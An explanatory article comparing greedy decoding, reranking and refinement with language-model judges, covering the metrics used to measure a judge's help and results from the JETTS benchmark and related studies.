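# Language-model judges at test time: refinement, reranking and greedy decoding compared

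## What are greedy decoding, reranking and refinement, and what does the judge do?

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The simplest way to use one is to ask a question and accept the first answer. A user with computing time to spare can instead ask for ten answers and keep one, or send an answer back for correction. Researchers call this test-time scaling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as doing more computation while a model is in use, typically without making lasting changes to the model.

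A "reasoning" model can use extra computation to produce a single answer by writing out a long chain of thought first. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) classes this as internal scaling, and it classes methods that sample several answers or use a second model to evaluate them as external scaling. Reranking and refinement are external. One model, the generator, writes complete answers, and another, the judge, evaluates them in text. In reranking, the judge picks one of several answers. In refinement, the judge writes criticism to guide the generator's revisions of an answer. The usual baseline for both is greedy decoding, which produces one answer without a judge.

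### How a model writes an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out the arithmetic. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

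$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before the $t$-th.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. It takes little compute and is reproducible, but it does not guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "She" (0.4), and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "She". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces an answer with probability 0.18, although the best answer opening with "She" has probability 0.36. The most probable answer is also not always a good one. Welleck and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string.

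Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. The decoding rule divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. With three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67 per cent chance at temperature 1, 87 per cent at 0.5 and 51 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

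Strict greedy decoding suits some current models better than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Most models that answered without reasoning did worse as the temperature rose, two Gemma 4 models barely changed, and gpt-oss:20b with its longer reasoning switched on did better. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models because low temperatures raise the risk that the model repeats the same reasoning in a loop. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) left the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 models unset because temperature has become a less prominent setting for such models. For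 a reasoning model, the fair baseline is therefore often one answer at the provider's default temperature rather than a greedy one.

### One word problem, three strategies

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems that later studies of reranking and refinement often use. In one problem, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning and 82 yesterday evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? This morning's milking gave 50 gallons, for a total of 200. She sold 176 of them, for $616.

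The model outputs below are invented to illustrate the procedures. Suppose that under greedy decoding the generator finds the 200 gallons, multiplies by 3.50 and answers 700, without first subtracting the 24 unsold gallons. Running it again gives the same answer.

For reranking, the user raises the temperature and samples five answers, the candidates, which come out as 700, 616, 700, 504 and 700. (The 504 comes from reading "18 gallons fewer" as "18 gallons".) Under pointwise scoring, the judge rates each candidate separately, and the highest score wins. Under pairwise comparison, it reads two candidates at a time and names the better one, and the candidate that wins the most of the ten possible pairings is chosen. If the judge picks the correct answer, the user gets 616. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, which introduced the JETTS benchmark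 for judges. They used ten candidates per question: the greedy answer and nine samples at temperature 1. Because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, they submitted every pair twice, in both orders, and gave each candidate half a point when the two verdicts disagreed.

Refinement starts from one answer, here the greedy answer of 700. The judge reads it and writes a critique pointing out that the solution counts all 200 gallons as sold, although 24 remain unsold. The generator receives the question, its own answer and the critique, and writes a new solution that subtracts the 24 unsold gallons and gets 616. The judge then critiques the new solution, and the loop ends if the critique lists nothing to correct.

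Implementations differ in how the loop ends and what the generator sees. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) allowed at most four rounds and could also stop earlier if the critique contained a stop signal. The prompt included all earlier versions and critiques so that the model would not repeat old mistakes, and the last version was returned. Zhou and colleagues gave the generator only the current answer with the judge's score and explanation, and told it to reply "No revision needed" if the judge had found nothing to improve. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested Self-Refine with up to ten rounds and had the model write each solution from scratch instead of editing the old one.

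None of these stopping rules can use the correct answer. The loop stops when a critique lists no faults or the rounds run out, so if the judge overlooks the unsold milk, it can stop at 700 as easily as at 616.

### What the judge produces

A judge is a language model with an evaluation prompt. It may be a general-purpose model, a model further trained for evaluation, or, as in Self-Refine, the generator itself under a different prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three formats: choosing between two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same three. The last is mostly useful for evaluating models after the fact, since a user with a reference solution would not need to choose among candidates.

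In the prompts that Zhou and colleagues print for one family of judges, the model first writes its reasoning and then a verdict in a fixed format. The verdict is "A" or "B" for a pair, with ties forbidden, or a whole number from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and a program extracts it. Reranking makes no further use of the reasoning, but refinement uses it as the critique. Some judge models are trained to output only a preference, so they can rerank answers but can't guide a revision. The study's refinement tests included only the six of its ten judges that could both rate a single answer and criticise it.

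A model can solve a problem and still be an unreliable judge of answers to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved an elementary sum when asked directly, but misjudged it when the prompt contained other models' answers. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it included a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current judges. The more important point is that a judge reads the candidate's argument before giving a verdict, and a plausible argument can sway that verdict.

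A reward model can replace the judge in reranking, but it returns only a number, with no explanation. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was a reward model of the kind *V-STaR* (2024) calls "outcome-supervised". They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. That number is enough to rank candidates, but it gives a generator very little information for revising an answer. For example, a score of 0.2 for the answer 700 indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify the missing subtraction.

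Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer and uses no evaluator. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bases it on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. Voting can fail when candidates share a mistake, as three of the five did in the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk. The vote there returns 700, and only an evaluator that reads the solutions could pick the one correct answer, 616. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't choose among five essays, because each would get one vote.

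Programs can also check answers, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes systems that select answers with such checkers where they exist and use voting or reward models elsewhere. Persuasive wording has no effect on a unit test, but somebody has to write the test. For an ordinary word problem, the only mechanical check is comparison with an answer key, which exists in a benchmark but not in real use. Answer keys also contain mistakes. In another GSM8K problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, six people at a party have 36 cans of soda. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and gets 11, so a checker using that key would reject the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 per cent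 of their problems contain errors this serious.

### Choosing an answer and changing one

Reranking can return only what the generator has sampled. If 616 had not been among the five candidates, even a perfect judge would have chosen a wrong answer. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, identify this as the weakness of parallel sampling, which does poorly on problems that the model is unlikely to solve in one attempt. If a single attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, ten independent samples include a correct answer less than 10 per cent of the time.

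In refinement, the generator writes each new answer with its earlier attempt and a critique in the prompt, which changes the probabilities of the answers it might give. A solution that was improbable given the question alone may become probable given the remark about unsold milk. Zhou and colleagues call these probabilities the generator's output distribution, which the judge reweighs in reranking and modifies directly in refinement. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a compiler's error message, which a reranker can use only to rank one program above another, while a refiner can use it to repair the faulty line.

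Refinement can make an answer worse because the generator writes a new one. Suppose the first answer had been 616, which is correct, but the judge had objected that the solution ignores 24 of the 200 gallons. A generator that follows this advice will change its answer to 700, and if the refinement loop returns only its last version, the correct answer is lost. In reranking, a bad judge can pass over the right candidate, but it cannot introduce a mistake that the generator had not already made, and the right candidate is still in the set for a better judge to find.

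One safeguard is to keep every version and let the judge choose among them at the end. Zhou and colleagues generalize this as (N,M)-refinement, in which the generator writes N starting answers and revises each up to M times, giving up to N(M+1) answers. A final reranking then selects one, though a user can skip that step and take the last revision. Their experiments used (1,9)-refinement, one answer with up to nine revisions, to match the ten candidates in their reranking test. In the same notation, (10,0) is plain reranking of ten candidates and (1,0) is a single answer. Designs such as (5,1), five drafts with one revision each, also give ten answers, but the amount of computation differs because every revision needs a critique first and a longer prompt.

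### Origins

Researchers in parsing and speech recognition used reranking long before large language models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one their verifier ranked first, which helped about as much as using a model 30 times larger. In 2022 Wang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a majority vote over 40 samples, and Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4 per cent of GSM8K, against 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes, critiques and revises its own answers, and reported gains averaging about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. Mathematics improved hardly at all, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good for 94 per cent of the problems. The language-model judge came from separate work that year by Zheng and colleagues, who wanted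 a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. By 2025 Zhou and colleagues were testing such judges as both rerankers and critics, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extends judge-based selection from single answers to long runs of agents that use tools, execute code or control robots.

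## How is a judge's help measured against greedy, random and oracle selection?

A judge's help is the difference between the score of the answers it picks and the score the user would have got without it. To gauge the size of that difference, researchers compare the judge with other ways of choosing an answer. Greedy selection takes the least compute, because it uses the greedy answer every time and skips the sampling. Random selection picks any candidate with equal probability, so its expected score is the candidates' average. Oracle selection always picks the best candidate, so on a right-or-wrong task it succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct. It needs the answer key, so nobody can use it in practice, but on a benchmark its score is the most that any reranker could achieve with those candidates.

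### Helpfulness and recovery

Let $G$, $R$ and $O$ be the average scores of greedy decoding, random selection and oracle selection over a dataset, and let $J$ be the average score of the judge's picks. Zhou and colleagues divide the judge's gain over greedy decoding by the largest gain available and call the result normalized helpfulness. Recovery has the same form but starts from random selection:

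$$\text{helpfulness}=\frac{J-G}{O-G}\qquad\qquad \text{recovery}=\frac{J-R}{O-R}$$

A perfect judge scores 1 on both measures. The ten candidates in JETTS include the greedy answer, so always choosing that answer gives a helpfulness of 0, and a negative value means that using the judge gave worse results than greedy decoding.

The table below applies the formulas to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The judges SFR-Judge 70B and Prometheus 7B have 70 billion and 7 billion parameters. The problem counts and recovery values are calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.

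| How the answer is chosen | Correct (%) | Problems solved | Helpfulness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82.08 | about 1,083 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Prometheus 7B | 85.22 | 1,124 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Greedy decoding | 85.67 | 1,130 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote | 90.83 | 1,198 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 93.71 | 1,236 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Oracle selection | 96.44 | 1,272 | 1 | 1 |

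On 142 problems, the greedy answer was wrong but another candidate was right. SFR-Judge 70B gained a net 106 problems over greedy decoding, or 0.75 of the possible gain. A majority vote would have gained 68 without a judge, so a high helpfulness score doesn't mean that the whole gain required one.

Prometheus recovers 22 per cent of the gap between random and oracle selection, so it can tell good solutions from bad ones to some extent. It still solves six fewer problems than greedy decoding. The nine sampled answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time on average, four points less often than the greedy answer, and Prometheus's selection made up only part of that difference.

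Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, pairs recovery with top-1 accuracy, the probability that the judge's favourite is the best candidate:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy}=P\left(\arg\max_i s_i=\arg\max_i q_i\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score for candidate $i$ and $q_i$ is its true quality. Ties for the top score are broken at random. Top-1 accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores how much quality is lost when the judge misses the best candidate. In one of Landesberg's examples, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that picks the second-best gets 0.70, which is less than the 0.74 that random selection would average. If the qualities are instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.30, picking the second-best achieves 97 per cent of the possible gain over random selection. Top-1 accuracy counts both picks as failures.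 It also works poorly for word problems, where seven of ten candidates may be equally correct.

### The break-even rule

How much recovery does a judge need before it beats greedy decoding? The judge wins when $J>G$. Subtracting $R$ from both sides and dividing by $O-R$ gives

$$\text{recovery}>b,\qquad b=\frac{G-R}{O-R}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, $b$ is 3.59/14.36, or 0.25. Prometheus falls just short of it. The same algebra converts one measure into the other:

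$$\text{helpfulness}=\frac{\text{recovery}-b}{1-b}$$

The break-even point varies widely with the generator and the dataset. These values are calculated from the greedy, random and oracle scores in JETTS. MATH consists of competition problems, here from the hardest level. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended instructions and is scored by win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Generator and dataset | Greedy | Random | Oracle | Break-even recovery |
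|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 95.15 | 91.65 | 97.88 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 66.39 | 55.28 | 80.14 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.67 | 82.08 | 96.44 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 24.70 | 21.98 | 53.47 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 95.22 | 95.22 | 98.56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AlpacaEval | 52.01 | 56.76 | 76.52 | −0.24 |

Sampling at temperature 1 lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by about eleven points compared with greedy decoding, so a judge has to close nearly half of the gap between random and oracle selection just to match greedy decoding. With Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, a random candidate instead beats the greedy answer by almost five points. Selecting with the judge Skywork-Critic 8B gave a score of 55.98 there. The judge's helpfulness is 0.16, but its recovery is −0.04, which means a random pick would have scored slightly higher.

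Helpfulness is the measure for a user deciding whether reranking beats a single greedy answer. Recovery is a better guide to the judge's skill because it removes any gain or loss from sampling alone. If a study reports only one of them, readers can't calculate the other unless the study also gives the greedy, random and oracle scores.

### Ratios for refinement

Measuring a judge's helpfulness requires an upper limit on how much it could help, and refinement has no natural one. In reranking, the ten candidates exist before the judge reads them, so the best candidate is the same for every judge. In refinement, each new answer depends on the previous critique, so a different judge would lead the generator to different answers. A critique that spelled out the solution could produce a correct answer to almost any problem.

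Zhou and colleagues also compute, as a diagnostic, the best achievable score among the answers that one judge's critiques produced. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it was 90.98 with SFR-Judge 70B and 86.50 with the 8-billion-parameter version. This score would work badly in the denominator of helpfulness, because a judge whose critiques never lead to a better answer lowers the score it is measured against. When the small SFR-Judge criticised Qwen2.5-32B's answers to GSM8K, the greedy score and the best achievable score were both 95.22, so helpfulness would have been zero divided by zero.

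Zhou and colleagues therefore use ratios. If $F$ is the score after refinement and $J$ is the score when the same judge reranks an equal number of sampled answers, then

$$\delta^{(\mathrm{RR})}=\frac{F}{J},\qquad \delta^{(\mathrm{G})}=\frac{F}{G},\qquad \delta^{(\mathrm{Eff})}=\min\left(\delta^{(\mathrm{RR})},\delta^{(\mathrm{G})}\right)=\frac{F}{\max(J,G)}$$

The last of these, the effective improvement ratio, exceeds 1 only if refinement beats both alternatives. With SFR-Judge 70B as the critic, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.14 on GSM8K after refinement. That is 1.052 times the greedy score but 0.962 times the reranking score, so the effective ratio is 0.962. With Prometheus 7B as the critic, the refined score was 85.06 and the effective ratio was 0.993.

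Prometheus gets the higher ratio, even though its refined answers were right five points less often, because SFR-Judge 70B is a strong reranker and so has a larger denominator. The effective ratio is useful for deciding whether to refine or rerank with a judge one already has. $\delta^{(\mathrm{G})}$ is more informative for choosing the judge that writes the best critiques, which the effective ratio measures poorly.

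Averages of these ratios have two smaller problems. Hard datasets have more influence, because a gain of one percentage point raises $\delta^{(\mathrm{G})}$ by 0.04 when the greedy score is 24.70 but by only 0.01 when it is 95.68. Taking the minimum of the two ratios also biases the average somewhat downward. If refinement were exactly as good as both alternatives, chance would push at least one ratio below 1 in most experiments, and the average minimum would be below 1 too, so an average of 0.99 is weak evidence of harm.

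### Why a judge's usual scores mislead

Most judges are instead evaluated by their agreement with human ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two ways. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score, corrected for chance. The results can differ because a judge that scores every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with the human raters but never gives the same score.

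That fault is harmless for reranking because the same candidate still comes first. Reranking depends on how well the judge ranks answers to the same question, which a high correlation over a whole dataset does not establish. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over the four answers is 0.95 because the judge gives higher scores to the answers to the easy question. But it picks the worse answer to each question, so its recovery is −1.

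Landesberg measured how far this happens with a real judge. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four candidates from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. Over all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference, a quality score that came with the data. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its answers, which leaves only the differences between candidates, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Recovery was 21 per cent. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

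The gap arises because most of the variance in the scores comes from differences between prompts, which account for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. Only the remaining 26 and 19 per cent is relevant to choosing a candidate. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore adds only $0.27\times\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}$, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation, and agreement about whole prompts adds the other 0.41. A judge that ordered the four candidates at random could still show an overall correlation of 0.41.

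Landesberg's study had no greedy baseline, so we can't tell whether the 21 per cent was enough to match greedy decoding. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would be below the break-even point on GSM8K but above it on MATH.

The pattern is not peculiar to GPT-5. On a sample of 500 of the prompts, Landesberg compared five other judges:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
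| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

All five judges have newer successors, so the levels are a poor guide to the best judges now available. The gap between the two correlations appears in every row and is the more durable finding. Within-prompt correlation predicts recovery fairly well, though Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower correlation.

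Landesberg also estimated that a judge choosing among four candidates needs a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for 25 per cent recovery, 0.42 for 50 per cent and 0.76 for 75 per cent. The lowest threshold looks somewhat optimistic, because GPT-5 in the main experiment, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B all exceeded 0.17 without reaching 25 per cent. One likely cause is that judges often give several candidates the same score, so the choice among them is random.

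Mathematics is a useful check because the reference labels are objective. Landesberg used 512 problems, each with 32 candidate solutions labelled right or wrong. Most of the variance in those labels was within problems, which left less room for inflation. The two correlations were closer together (0.38 and 0.30), but recovery was still only 30 per cent.

### Easy comparisons and small judges

The choice of candidates can make a judge look better than it is, as much as the choice of metric can. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, because the judge could easily reject that answer, even though it was no better at separating the four serious candidates.

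Reranking usually involves the opposite situation, in which several samples from one generator closely resemble each other. A small pilot by Landesberg reproduced this with four samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The overall correlation was 0.70, and recovery was 2.2 per cent. With only 24 prompts, the recovery figure could easily have been quite different, but the two results together are a reason to be wary of relying on the correlation.

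In RewardBench, a widely used test for judges and reward models, a judge picks the better of two answers from different generators, so it can often find the right one from its style or formatting. Skywork-Critic 8B is only about 4 per cent less accurate on this test than the 70-billion-parameter version. In JETTS, where all the candidates for a question come from one generator, Zhou and colleagues found an average reranking helpfulness of 0.039 for the small version and 0.177 for the large one. Small judges in general scored close to large ones on RewardBench but fell behind in reranking.

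### Where the measures break down

Helpfulness becomes unstable when the oracle score is close to the greedy score. HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, has only 164 problems, and for the generator Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the gap between greedy and oracle selection is 12 of them, so each problem won or lost changes helpfulness by 0.08. The judge Prometheus 7B lost 19 and scored −1.59. On GSM8K, the same judge scored −0.28 when it lost eight problems with Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, but −0.04 when it lost six with Llama-3.1-8B. Helpfulness can't rise above 1 but has no lower limit, so a few such cases can drag down a judge's average over many datasets. Reporting the number of problems gained and lost beside the ratio would avoid most of the confusion.

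The oracle score can also be too high. On mathematics problems, oracle selection accepts any candidate with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is faulty, and a larger pool contains more such candidates. A judge that correctly rejects them gets a lower helpfulness score. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case with beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps many branches. Llama-3.1-8B's oracle score on MATH was 93.28 with beam search, compared with 53.47 with ten ordinary candidates. They consider the mathematics oracle scores in that experiment likely to be severe overestimates.

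Open-ended tasks often have no answer key, so another language model judges the "true" quality. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo for this, and a reranking judge may do well there partly because it shares GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, SFR-Judge 70B had a helpfulness of 0.48 on AlpacaEval but only 0.12 on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows its instructions. For Prometheus 7B the figures were 0.28 and −0.37. The tasks also differ in other ways, so shared preferences are only one possible explanation. A preference for long answers, the best-known bias of this kind, can't account for all of the gain, because SFR-Judge 70B also raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.3 to 37.2 per cent. That correction doesn't remove other common preferences, such as those about tone or layout. Landesberg likewise takes the reference scores in the main experiment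 as given and describes them as proxies for true quality.

### Is greedy decoding a fair baseline?

Greedy decoding was usually a strong baseline for the generators in JETTS, which answered without a long reasoning phase. The advice to sample, already common for reasoning models, now extends to some models that answer directly. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the page of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the user PhilippeEiffel complains that two parts of the documentation disagree about the settings, and quotes the developer's advice to use temperature 1.0 for reasoning tasks even with thinking mode switched off. According to the model description on DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* page, that model's published benchmark scores also came from sampling, mostly at temperature 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without.

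For such a model, a greedy baseline may overstate the judge's help. If greedy decoding lowers $G$, helpfulness rises even when the judge picks at random, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval. Researchers who instead use one answer at the recommended settings as the baseline should average the scores of several samples, because a single score is noisy.

If the baseline answer comes from the same generator at the same settings as the candidates, its expected score is the candidates' average score, $R$. Replacing $G$ with $R$ makes the break-even recovery zero and makes helpfulness equal to recovery. A judge then improves on the single answer if it picks better than chance, although the extra samples and the judging still require additional compute.

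## When does reranking by a judge beat greedy decoding?

A judge beats greedy decoding only if its recovery exceeds the break-even point. Judges from 2024 often fell short of that point, except on open-ended instructions. Some newer judges exceed it easily on mathematics and by a smaller margin on harder programming tasks. Most of the evidence comes from the JETTS benchmark. Zhou and colleagues released the benchmark with its candidate answers, so later judges could choose among the same ones.

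### The JETTS experiment

JETTS has eight datasets. GSM8K, MATH (1,324 problems) and CHAMP (270 competition problems) test mathematics. HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) test code generation, and BigCodeBench has the most complex instructions. AlpacaEval and IFEval test instruction following.

Eight models generated the answers. Four of them (Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B) answered all the questions, while two mathematics models and two coding models answered only those in their own field. Only eight of the resulting 44 combinations of generator and dataset involve instruction following, so the averages mostly reflect mathematics and code.

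Each question comes with the ten candidates described earlier. For the nine samples, the generator drew each token from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent, which excludes very unlikely tokens. The ten judges have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Nine can compare answers in pairs, but the tenth, Themis, can only rate one answer at a time. The table gives each judge's mean helpfulness under the format that worked best for it.

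| Selector | Mean helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B) | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
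| Random selection | −0.193 |

All ten judges did better than random selection, but four did worse than greedy decoding. Random selection scored −0.193, so a judge must recover roughly 16% of the gap between random and oracle selection to match greedy decoding. Those four judges recovered less than that on average. The best judge closed less than a fifth of the gap between greedy decoding and oracle selection.

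### Instruction following, mathematics and code

Nearly all the judges helped most on instruction following, helped less on mathematics, and were mostly harmful on code. The reward models and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a judging prompt showed the same pattern.

The instruction-following result comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where reranking by each of the nine pairwise judges beat greedy decoding for all four generators. Qwen2.5-32B's win rate, for example, rose from 32.92 to between 41.36 and 47.78, depending on the judge. On IFEval, which a program scores, reranking beat greedy decoding for only 14 of the 36 judge-generator pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, it scored below greedy decoding with all nine judges. Another language model scores AlpacaEval, and preferences it shares with the judges may account for part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

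In mathematics, pairwise judging beat greedy decoding on average on GSM8K and MATH but not on CHAMP. The CHAMP result is due to the two large Qwen models. With Qwen2.5-32B, greedy decoding solved 75.19 per cent of the problems, while the ten candidates averaged 70.67 per cent and the best judge reached only 72.96 per cent. All nine judges also fell short of greedy decoding with Qwen2.5-72B. But with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy decoding solved 62.96 per cent, and every judge improved on it by between 2 and 10 points. CHAMP is small, and greedy decoding's 4.5-point lead over the candidates' average with Qwen2.5-32B amounts to 12 problems, so some of it may be luck.

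On the code benchmark MBPP+, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 66.14 with greedy decoding and 62.12 with random selection. None of the nine specialised pairwise judges reached the greedy score, and eight did worse than random selection. Those eight must have favoured something that made a program slightly less likely to pass its tests. With the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, reranking the same candidates scored 65.87, better than with any of the nine specialised judges.

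Reranking with the Llama model, which had no specialised training as a judge, did about as well as greedy decoding overall. Judges of similar size with specialised training did much better on instruction following and moderately better on mathematics, but worse on code, sometimes by a lot. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis on instruction following in the judges' training. They also gave SFR-Judge 8B separate criteria for mathematics and code that put correctness first, but this did not close the gap between domains.

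### Does the judge have to be larger than the generator?

Zhou and colleagues plotted helpfulness against the ratio of judge size to generator size. In mathematics, helpfulness rose significantly with the ratio, but its average was negative when the judge was about a tenth of the generator's size, as with an 8B judge and a 70B generator. Average helpfulness was positive at every ratio in instruction following and negative at every ratio in code.

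The ratio of judge size to generator size rises when the judge gets larger or the generator gets smaller, so judge size has to be tested with the generator held fixed. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator on MATH, SFR-Judge scored 29.98 at both 8 billion and 12 billion parameters and 36.71 at 70 billion, so a larger judge helped, but not at every step. SFR-Judge 8B also raised Llama-3.1-70B from 43.81 to 48.11 on MATH, an exception to the rule that small judges can't help large generators.

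If a large model is available to judge a small generator's responses, it may be better to have the large model answer instead. JETTS allows a direct comparison because SFR-Judge 70B is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B, reranked by SFR-Judge 70B | Judge's helpfulness | Llama-3.1-70B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.67 | 93.71 | 0.75 | 95.53 |
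| MATH | 24.70 | 36.71 | 0.42 | 43.81 |
| CHAMP | 29.26 | 34.07 | 0.16 | 47.41 |
| HumanEval+ | 63.35 | 67.68 | 0.26 | 75.61 |
| MBPP+ | 54.50 | 56.88 | 0.11 | 65.08 |
| BigCodeBench | 31.67 | 36.05 | 0.17 | 45.44 |
| IFEval | 72.83 | 74.68 | 0.12 | 84.29 |
| AlpacaEval | 27.26 | 40.54 | 0.48 | 35.48 |

The judge improved on greedy decoding on all eight datasets, which makes this one of the most favourable pairings in the study. But on seven of them, a single greedy answer from the 70B model was better still. It also took far less compute, since comparing ten candidates in pairs, in both orders, takes 90 calls to the judge. Reranking a small model's answers with a large judge therefore made little sense on these tasks, apart from AlpacaEval. Helpfulness doesn't capture this because it only compares reranking with greedy decoding from the same generator.

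### Majority vote and reward models

On GSM8K and MATH, no judge in JETTS reliably beat majority vote, which takes less compute. On GSM8K, only the 70B versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic improved much on the vote, and only for the weaker generators. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B did, beating the vote by 3.6 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 4.0 with DeepSeek-Math-7B, but it lost by 0.7 with Llama-3.1-70B and 1.1 with Qwen2.5-72B.

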